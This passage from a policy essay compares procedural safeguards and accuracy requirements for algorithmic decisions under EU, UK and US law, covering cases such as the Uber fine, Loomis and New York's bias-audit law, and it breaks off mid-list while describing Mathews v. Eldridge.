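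Consumers also often agree early, but only because they have no choice. In the camera case, the terms of purchase required John to go to arbitration. Participants gave that procedure an average fairness rating of 3.6 when a human arbitrator decided, compared with 5.0 for sentencing by a human judge. The cases differed in many other ways, so compulsory arbitration may not explain the lower rating. Still, the rating is a reason not to assume that people think a procedure is fair just because they accepted it in a contract. A company that wanted real consent could offer a human arbitrator at the same price and speed.

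A criminal defendant can't choose the court. Offering an AI judge as an option would not fully solve this, because someone in jail awaiting trial might accept whichever judge was available first. The state would need a justification that holds even for defendants who object, and Lazar's argument about authority applies fully here. Greater accuracy would be part of that justification, since wrongful convictions do great harm. But citizens would also have to decide how much mercy they want from judges and who should be accountable for it. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate a machine they could not influence the way they now influence courts through appointments.

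Accuracy helps least when the law supports either answer, because there is no independently correct result for an AI judge to find. That makes these cases closer to Rawls's fair bet than to his criminal trial. Posner said in the lecture that for such cases he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

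## What do present laws ask for, fair procedure or good performance?

Present laws mostly require fair procedure. Many would allow an organisation to make decisions with software that is often wrong, as long as it gave people notice, reasons or access to a human decision-maker. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Act, which from December 2027 will require systems for hiring, credit and similar uses to be accurate, though it sets no minimum accuracy. None of the statutes below would allow a system without safeguards just because it was accurate. Credit reporting law has required both fair procedure and accuracy since 1970, but few other laws do.

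### Europe's rule against decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European regulators read the article as a prohibition, so it protects even people who don't know about it.

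The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. If the call centre that rejected the applicant within an hour were in Europe, it would therefore need one of the exceptions. It could argue that it cannot fill the post without software because it received ten thousand applications, and regulators' guidelines sometimes accept that argument for shortlisting. The applicant could then ask for a person to look at her application. She would probably keep this right even if a recruiter chose among those who passed the screening, since nobody would have considered her. She would probably also keep it if a recruiter approved every rejection without reading the applications, because regulators expect the human to have real influence over the decision.

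None of this depends on how often the software is wrong. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the applicant could make the company correct a false entry about her qualifications, but it does not require the software to draw the right conclusion from true data. Its preamble recommends that organisations minimise errors, but this does not by itself create a binding duty.

Recruiters may soon face closer checks because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, plans a coordinated action on recruitment in 2027. Under the Board's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, national authorities that volunteer look into the same topic, and the Board combines their results and can follow them up.

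### The Uber fine

The largest fine under Article 22 followed a complaint that 171 French Uber drivers made through a human rights group. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, fined the company €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated them too low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. A driver could be flagged for seeming to take a needless detour to raise the fare, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

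The Dutch authority found that software had made serious decisions alone and that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, bases the first finding on the "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that drivers had suddenly lost their income. She added that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

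Both breaches are procedural, so Uber would have broken the law even if every driver the software suspected had committed fraud. Uber replied that drivers could dispute their suspensions. The word "first" in Verdier's statement matters here, because the regulator did not accept that a chance to complain afterwards made up for having no human involved at the start.

Uber also argued that it had done little harm. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that software had never removed a driver permanently, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Judging the case by its outcomes would require knowing how many drivers the software had wrongly suspected and how much income they lost. The regulators' public summaries give neither figure, and the Dutch authority did not need those figures to find a breach. Uber has appealed, and no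 court has given a final ruling.

The rule may become looser. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let a company rely on software alone even when a human could have made the decision.

### An explanation for a refused phone contract

Another GDPR provision, Article 15, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract helped clarify what this means in practice. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked how the check worked. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough, and the court that had to enforce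 this finding asked the EU's highest court what the company must do.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe to a customer the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

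The words "actually applied" matter to the dispute over whether AI decisions need to be transparent or merely justifiable. A good argument for refusing the contract, generated by a second algorithm, would not meet this standard if it had nothing to do with how the first algorithm reached its result. The Court's example of an acceptable explanation is close to the counterfactual kind that Pamuk criticises, since the customer could learn from it what would have got her the contract without being given any justification for the rule.

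The customer's case also shows how an explanation can help with accuracy. She was refused despite a good score, which suggests either a mistake or some further factor she did not know about, and she could not tell which without an explanation. The ruling entitles her to an explanation but not to the phone contract. If the company clearly explained a poor but lawful method, it would have met its duty to explain.

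### The AI Act asks for accuracy too

The EU's AI Act sets performance requirements for what it calls high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 15 requires them to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state the level of accuracy in the instructions.

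The Act does not say what level of accuracy is appropriate, and for most high-risk systems, including hiring software, the provider assesses its own compliance. A provider whose software wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants could declare that figure and argue that recruiters do no better. The employer would still learn the figure before buying, which neither the GDPR nor the American laws below guarantee.

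Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so lawmakers justified this procedural duty by its expected results.

Oversight may not always have those results, since bail judges have made a risk algorithm's recommendations worse. Article 15 sets a standard for the system, not for the decisions people make with its help. A company could therefore comply with both articles while its staff turned good recommendations into bad decisions.

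A rejected applicant has no direct claim under either article, though she can complain to a regulator. Article 86 lets her ask a company that relied on a high-risk system in a decision about her for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must seriously affect her, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right does not entitle her to a new decision, but unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human made the decision.

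The EU has postponed much of the Act, including Articles 14 and 15. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moved the requirements for hiring, credit and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

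*Article 113*, the Act's amended timetable, does not postpone Article 86, which therefore appears to have applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 113 does postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A rejected applicant may therefore find it hard to use the right before December 2027.

### Britain moves the human to the end

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rule on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally allowed organisations to let software make serious decisions alone. Organisations no longer need one of the three European exceptions unless they use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity. But they must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention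 on request.

In effect, Britain has replaced human involvement from the start with a right of appeal. A British company that suspended drivers automatically could now comply by telling them and having a person reconsider the cases of those who asked. A safeguard that people have to request costs less than one that covers everybody, and reviewers spend their time on cases where someone suspects a mistake. But it misses people who never ask, and most people refused credit never asked for their reports. Job seekers also valued an appeal less than having a human decide.

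People also cannot contest an automated decision if they do not know that software made it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It called the existing law "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. The committee heard about harms such as software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities.

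The committee recommends an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for companies that damage human rights. It also wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent harm, often the developer. These proposals would supplement individual rights with duties that apply whether or not anyone complains. A company could not make a banned use lawful by adding a safeguard such as an appeal.

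### Two secret scores in American courts

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but its constitution forbids the government to take away someone's liberty or property without due process. Two courts have had to decide how this applies to secret scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that the district used to decide whom to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test results compared with other teachers in the state. A private company, SAS, calculated them and kept its method secret. The teachers' expert had limited access to the software but could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them. A typing mistake or a bug could have led to a teacher's dismissal. Even when the district knew of a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, because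 recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

The teachers argued that the scores were too poor a measure for such serious decisions. The judge rejected this claim because the constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and a legitimate aim, and a crude measure can meet that standard. The teachers also argued that they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the judge allowed that claim to go to trial. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

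The teachers' argument that the scores were bad failed, but the district stopped using the scores for dismissals after they argued that nobody could check them. The ruling did not require SAS to publish its method, but a district would have trouble using scores to dismiss people while keeping the method secret. The call-centre applicant could not use this argument, because the constitution restricts public bodies and because the teachers, unlike the applicant, already had jobs they were legally entitled to keep.

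The defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016) was less successful. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica investigated, rated him as likely to reoffend. The judge mentioned the rating when refusing him probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighed different factors, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy.

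Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, it reasoned, because they came from his own answers and public records, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court did restrict how judges may use such scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that:

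- the company keeps its method secret;
- the score describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
- nobody had tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
- some studies suggest that it may wrongly rate minority offenders as high-risk too often;
- such tools need regular checks and updates as populations change.

The third warning shows how little the court required of the tool's performance. The court let judges see a score that nobody had shown to be accurate for the people they were sentencing, as long as someone told them that. The warnings also give the defendant no action to take. They might make judges more careful, but the experiments on reliance suggest that people who distrust a system reject its good advice as well as its bad.

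The two courts differed partly because a low score in Houston could itself be the reason for dismissal, while the score in Wisconsin was one consideration for a judge who could ignore it. Loomis, like the refused borrower, could dispute the facts behind his score but not the formula. The courts' distinction makes sense if the judge really can set the score aside, but it gave Loomis, who faced prison, less chance to examine his score than due process seemed to require for teachers facing dismissal.

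### An audit in New York, an appeal in Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

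The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum, so the employer does not have to raise it. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The ratio does not measure whether the software selects the right people, since selecting at random would usually produce a ratio close to 1.

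New York City's law gives candidates notice, but not a human decision or an appeal. Candidates may request an alternative selection process, but under the city's rules, employers do not have to provide one. Job seekers valued notice least of the safeguards that Wang and colleagues tested.

Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it passed a law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the state replaced it in May before it took effect. The new law has no general duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), although older discrimination laws still apply.

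The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. If the call centre were in Colorado, it would have to tell applicants that it uses software in its decisions. Within 30 days of rejecting the woman, it would have to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. She could then ask the call centre to correct false information about her and to have a person reconsider the decision.

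The law counts a review as human only if the reviewer has the power to overrule the software, training for the job and enough information to understand the main factors behind the result. She must look at the original evidence and may not simply defer to the software. This would exclude a recruiter who glances at the score and confirms it.

However, the employer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with ten thousand applicants might say it cannot afford to. The applicant can correct facts but has no right under the law to correct a score or prediction. She cannot sue under the new law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. The state budgeted $46,190 for the law's first year, enough for less than half of one full-time post.

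The law does not require software to be accurate or tested. Developers must tell their customers about known limitations, which could help a careful employer choose a better product. But a developer that never measured its software's error rate would have little to disclose. The law also excludes fraud prevention and covers only work that creates, or may create, an employment relationship, so it might not help drivers like those who complained about Uber.

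The details of the draft rules could still change. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general to give businesses at least another year to comply. The attorney general's office has so far said only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

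California's new rules start on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They require notice, an explanation and an opt-out for people when software makes important decisions about them with little human involvement. An employer does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person. It also does not have to offer one for hiring software that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Under this second exception, good performance can replace the opt-out, but the employer must still give notice.

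### A bad system with safeguards and a good one without

Suppose one employer's software wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. The employer tells applicants about the software, gives reasons, has a recruiter decide every case and lets applicants appeal. Another employer's software wrongly rejects only 2% of qualified applicants, but the employer tells applicants nothing, involves no human in its decisions and never reconsiders them.

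The first employer could comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, the British rules and Colorado's new law. In New York it would also need a bias audit, but the audit would not count wrongful rejections. Only Article 15 of the AI Act could make the error rate itself unlawful, and only if regulators decided that 30% was not "appropriate".

The second employer would break all of these laws if they covered its software. It would meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement but not its human oversight requirement. It would also meet the weak standard that the Houston district satisfied, a rational connection between the score and its purpose, but that standard applies only to public bodies.

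Discrimination law could apply to both employers, since it prohibits some results regardless of the procedure. In many American states, no general law requires a private employer's software to have good safeguards or a low error rate.

One reason for this pattern is that procedure is easier to check. A regulator can find out whether a human took part in a hiring decision without knowing which applicants were qualified. To measure wrongful rejections, the regulator would need a definition of "qualified" and evidence about people the employer never hired. But the law then relies on safeguards that do not necessarily reduce mistakes.

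| Law | Procedural duty | Performance duty | Can the decision subject invoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No serious decision by software alone, with exceptions; an explanation; human intervention and a right to contest when the exception is a contract or consent | Accurate personal data, but not accurate decisions | Yes, by complaining to a regulator or going to court |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Human oversight | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no set minimum | Only by complaining to a regulator; for most listed uses, the duties start in December 2027 |
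| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | Yes, but perhaps not before December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention on request and a right to contest | Accurate personal data, but not accurate decisions | Yes |
| US due process, as applied in Houston | A meaningful way to check a score that can cost someone a protected job | A rational connection between the score and its purpose | Yes, but only against public bodies |
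| US due process, as applied in *Loomis* | Warnings to the judge, other reasons for the sentence and a chance to check the facts used | Accurate facts about the defendant, but no proof that the score predicts well | Yes, by appealing against the sentence |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Notice | None; a yearly bias audit with no pass mark | She gets notice, but no human decision or appeal |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Notice, a description of the decision, correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable | None; developers disclose known limitations | She can make requests, but only the attorney general can enforce the law |
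| California's rules on automated decisions | Notice, an explanation and an opt-out or appeal | None in general; some hiring software that works can avoid the opt-out | She can make requests, but cannot sue under these rules |

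## Can fair procedures protect a bad system?

If fair procedures make people more willing to accept decisions, they can also lead people to accept bad ones, most likely when people can't see how often a system is wrong. A rejected applicant rarely learns whether she was better than those who got through, so she may judge the company by whether it explained its decision promptly and heard her politely. An employer whose software wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants could do both, comply with most current laws and receive few complaints. Cutting back these procedures would not improve the software, but regulators need ways to find out whether a safeguard has any effect.

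### A day in court

MacCoun tells of a colleague who watched lawyers negotiate a settlement without their clients present. One lawyer warned that his client might refuse it because she wanted a judge to hear her. So the judge put on his robe and let her tell her story from the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom. She then agreed to the settlement.

The settlement's terms may have been fair, and she may have been glad to speak. But the hearing could not change the terms, so it would presumably have worked as well if they had been bad. On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun how to make meetings between customers and claims staff more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

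Companies have a financial interest in seeming fair. Lind and others surveyed 996 people who had been fired or laid off. Whether these workers sued was more strongly linked to how they felt their employer had treated them at the end than to how much they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that employers would have saved $13,200 per dismissal if workers had seen their treatment as honest and respectful. Employers could make those savings by treating people decently, but they might save just as much by pretending convincingly.

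People can also think they have influence when they have none. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who spoke after hearing that the decision was final felt more in control than students who never spoke. The researchers expected the illusion to be stronger when a decision-maker hides that comments make no difference. A company could do this with an online form for "additional information" that nobody reads.

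Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos theorize that this happens because people want to know whether they can trust an authority, and when they can't judge its results, they judge its procedure instead. In their experiments, having a say affected people's sense of fairness less when they knew what others had received. In another experiment that MacCoun describes, people who were given independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair, however fair his trial had been.

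A fair procedure probably does little to protect a system that people can see is bad. This fits Martin and Waldman's finding that an appeal barely improved ratings of decisions that used race. It also suggests that publishing a system's error rate would make it harder for a company to use fair procedures to hide poor results.

### Explanations that explain nothing

An explanation may be reassuring even if it contains no information. In a 1970s experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% agreed if she said only that she had to make copies, which they could have guessed.

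Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to use an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones about calories and nutrients, and a third saw empty ones, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

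| Explanations | Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Chance alone would produce a difference in trust this large between no explanation and an empty one less than once in a hundred experiments. The evidence for the difference in salads is weaker, because chance would produce one that large about once in eleven experiments.

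The "empty" explanations also had some content. One told people that they would get the best result by following the recommendation, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed this confident claim rather than been soothed by the word "because". All the participants also had a background in IT, and little depended on their choice because the lunch was imaginary.

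Other experiments have found the opposite effect. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used software that classified images. They underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Plausible but misleading explanations made them less likely to follow the AI.

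A bad explanation can therefore raise or lower trust. It may be more likely to raise trust when people have no opinion of their own to compare it with. Most people have a view about a song, but few rejected applicants know how their application compared with others. Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Companies could do the same before claiming that an explanation helped people understand a decision.

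### A false sense of security

A safeguard can also falsely reassure lawmakers. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. The documents rarely cite evidence that human oversight works, and those that mention research usually express doubts about it, especially because people tend to rely too much on an algorithm's advice.

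Green's argument can be put in four steps:

1. Governments justify using risky algorithms by promising that a person will catch mistakes and consider each case individually.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise therefore makes governments feel safe in adopting algorithms that they ought to fix or reject.
4. When an algorithm does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the caseworker who approved the decision.

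The evidence supports the second step in many settings. Reviewers often make a good tool's decisions worse, although the child-protection workers in Allegheny County did catch many miscalculated scores. The third step is harder to prove because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the promise. It might have rejected the algorithm or used it with no human involved.

Green wants governments to adopt a two-stage process called institutional oversight, rather than ban algorithms or let them decide without human oversight. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must also provide evidence that they can do so effectively and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and it cannot use the algorithm until the public has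 reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

A benefit office that planned to have caseworkers check every refusal, for example, would have to test whether they notice wrongful refusals, and abandon the plan if they don't. If the algorithm violated people's basic rights or was untrustworthy, the office could not use it even with excellent caseworkers.

This is still a procedure, but it makes the agency examine results before it adopts the system. It could become a formality if officials wrote long justifications that nobody read. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, impact assessments, which resemble Green's first stage, raised perceived legitimacy no more than simple notice did. That may be an advantage here, because a safeguard that does little for perceived legitimacy is unlikely to make people trust a bad system.

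### Procedural fetishism

Even a safeguard that works may distract people from asking whether anyone should use the system at all. In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute calls the excessive focus on safeguards "procedural fetishism". Zalnieriute accepts that procedures can make AI decisions more accurate, consistent and fair, but argues that companies and governments use them to look responsible and politically neutral while keeping their power. Examples include Facebook's Oversight Board, and courts that impose safeguards on mass surveillance without deciding whether the surveillance is necessary.

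Suppose, for example, that a court explained a defendant's COMPAS risk score perfectly and let him challenge every part of it. He would have a much fairer procedure than Loomis had, but the court might still never ask whether it should sentence people partly for crimes they have not committed.

Zalnieriute would limit power first. The proposals include an international treaty that binds AI companies directly, laws that ban some uses of AI, and taxing or breaking up companies. These proposals would need separate arguments, because breaking up a large AI company would not obviously improve benefit decisions.

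It is hard to tell how often safeguards take the place of stricter rules. Colorado may be an example, because its legislature dropped a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination but kept notice, correction and review. But safeguards and stricter rules can go together. In Britain, Parliament's human rights committee asked for both bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and better redress for individuals.

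Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes a related argument about US government in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). American lawyers tend to assume that more procedure makes government agencies more legitimate and accountable. Bagley argues that it often slows agencies down and gives well-organised opponents more chances to block useful rules. On this view, an agency also earns legitimacy by doing its job well.

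Zalnieriute worries that procedure lets powerful organisations carry on as before, while Bagley worries that it stops government from acting. Bagley's argument also counts against Green's remedy. If a benefit office had to wait two years for public approval of a good algorithm, claimants would get slower or less accurate decisions in the meantime. Opponents of the algorithm would see the delay as protection, and whether they were right would depend on how good the algorithm was.

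### New York's missing audits

The best evidence of how an AI safeguard works in practice comes from the bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring software. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers for these audits in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer.

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
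|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have sent notices by email. The law covers only software that plays a large enough part in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

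In the audits that employers published, only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators generally start to suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

Employers have a reason to hide bad audit results. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, so an employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing. If many employers withhold bad results, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

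*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reported less favorable results from a later and larger collection. It found 116 audits published by early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of these audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8, so employers had not hidden every poor result.

The audits also had serious gaps. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. A few auditors tested software by inventing applicants and giving them random scores. With enough applicants, this would produce ratios close to 1 no matter how the real software behaved. One company said its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening, but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

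The city did little to correct any of this. It checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the state comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations. They also called the city's helpline with test questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The city has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

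Bias audits probably do little to make applicants accept bad software, since few applicants will ever find one and job seekers did not value them much. The audits are most likely to falsely reassure employers choosing software and politicians who think they have dealt with the problem.

### Would less procedure help?

Repealing New York's law would end the false reassurance, but it would not make any hiring software fairer, and outsiders would lose the only information many employers have published about their software. Similarly, if an employer abolishes appeals because they rarely succeed, the software goes on rejecting the same qualified people, and the few who would have won their appeals are rejected too. Abolishing a safeguard improves decisions only if the safeguard was causing mistakes, or if the money and attention it used go to something better.

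Appeals can also reveal mistakes that nobody would otherwise record. An employer finds out when it has hired someone who can't do the job, but it never sees how well the people it rejected would have done. An appeal may be the employer's only sign that the software misread a licence or skipped a page. Credit disputes can likewise alert a credit bureau to mistakes it would otherwise miss.

As with credit scores, this defence works better against wrong facts than against bad predictions, because a rejected applicant can rarely tell that her score is too low. People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of everyone the system rejected. An employer could estimate its mistakes better by having people review a random sample of all rejections, contested or not.

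Another reply is that weak safeguards should be strengthened. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would have to use a standard format, keep old audits available and check for bias against more groups. These changes would make it harder to hide a bad result or quietly replace it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) identifies another gap in New York's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

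However often a safeguard fails, its supporters can say it was too weak. To take the objection seriously, they need to say in advance what would persuade them that the safeguard doesn't work.

### How to recognise an empty safeguard

Regulators and employers can measure several things that separate a working safeguard from an empty one. Each can mislead on its own.

| What to check | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
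|---|---|---|
| Share of appeals that succeed | Almost none do | The system makes few mistakes |
| Time per review | Reviewers could not have read the file | The case turns on one simple fact |
| Reviewer's power | Reviewers need permission to reverse a decision, or suffer for doing so | A second check prevents bad reversals |
| Response to confirmed errors | The same error keeps happening | The errors have no common cause |

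Suppose the call centre receives 1,000 appeals and reverses ten rejections. Its software may be excellent, or its reviewers may be approving whatever it did. To find out, the company could mix 50 test files into the appeals without telling the reviewers which they are. Each would contain an obvious mistake, such as the software missing a required licence. If the reviewers corrected 45 of the 50, the low success rate would suggest that the software makes few obvious mistakes. If they corrected only two, the appeal would be nearly worthless as a check on the software.

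Credit bureaus deleted many disputed entries only because nobody had finished checking them in time, so a high success rate doesn't prove careful review either.

Review time is easier to measure. A recruiter who reviews 1,000 rejections in an eight-hour day spends about 29 seconds on each, too little to read and consider an application. Ten minutes on each would show only that she had time to read them. She might still agree with the software every time because she saw its score first. To check, the company could have her judge some applications without the score and compare those decisions with her usual ones.

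Useful evidence of reviewers' power includes how often they reverse decisions, who can overrule them, and whether those who disagree with the software get worse performance ratings or miss their targets. Job titles and written policies are weaker evidence. For example, a reviewer may have full authority to reverse a rejection but know that her manager counts only how many cases she closes.

MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. The call centre could ask people who appeal how likely they think they are to win. If they expect a 30% chance and the true figure is 1%, some of their trust probably comes from a mistake. The company could correct that mistake by publishing the success rate, then see whether applicants still thought the process was fair.

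The last check is what the organisation does after someone finds an error. If the software missed one applicant's licence because of how she formatted her CV, it probably did the same to others who never appealed. A company that takes appeals seriously would fix the fault, search its past rejections for the same problem and reopen the affected cases. A regulator could ask every organisation for a list of confirmed errors, with the dates when each was found and its cause was fixed.

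## When should oversight put procedure first?

Oversight should put procedure first when people cannot agree on the correct decision, when only the person affected can see a mistake, or when that person can neither refuse the decision nor go elsewhere. It should put performance first when anyone can soon check the results, when mistakes could kill or injure people, or when the decision is not about anyone in particular. Putting procedure first means requiring a safeguard even without proof that it reduces mistakes, while putting performance first means asking for that proof before adding it. Many decisions meet conditions from both lists, so it helps to start by estimating the burdens a safeguard adds and what it prevents.

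### Eldridge's benefits

The US Supreme Court set out a balancing test for this in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976). Mashaw criticised the test, but American courts still use it.

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a strained back, and was later found to have diabetes. In March 1972 he told a state agency, in answer to its questionnaire, that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote that he no longer seemed disabled, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His payments ended after July.

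Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider and, if that failed, had a hearing. He sued instead, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court had given welfare recipients that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Two lower courts agreed with Eldridge, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two, according to a summary by the legal publisher FindLaw.

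Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, named three factors for courts to weigh:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
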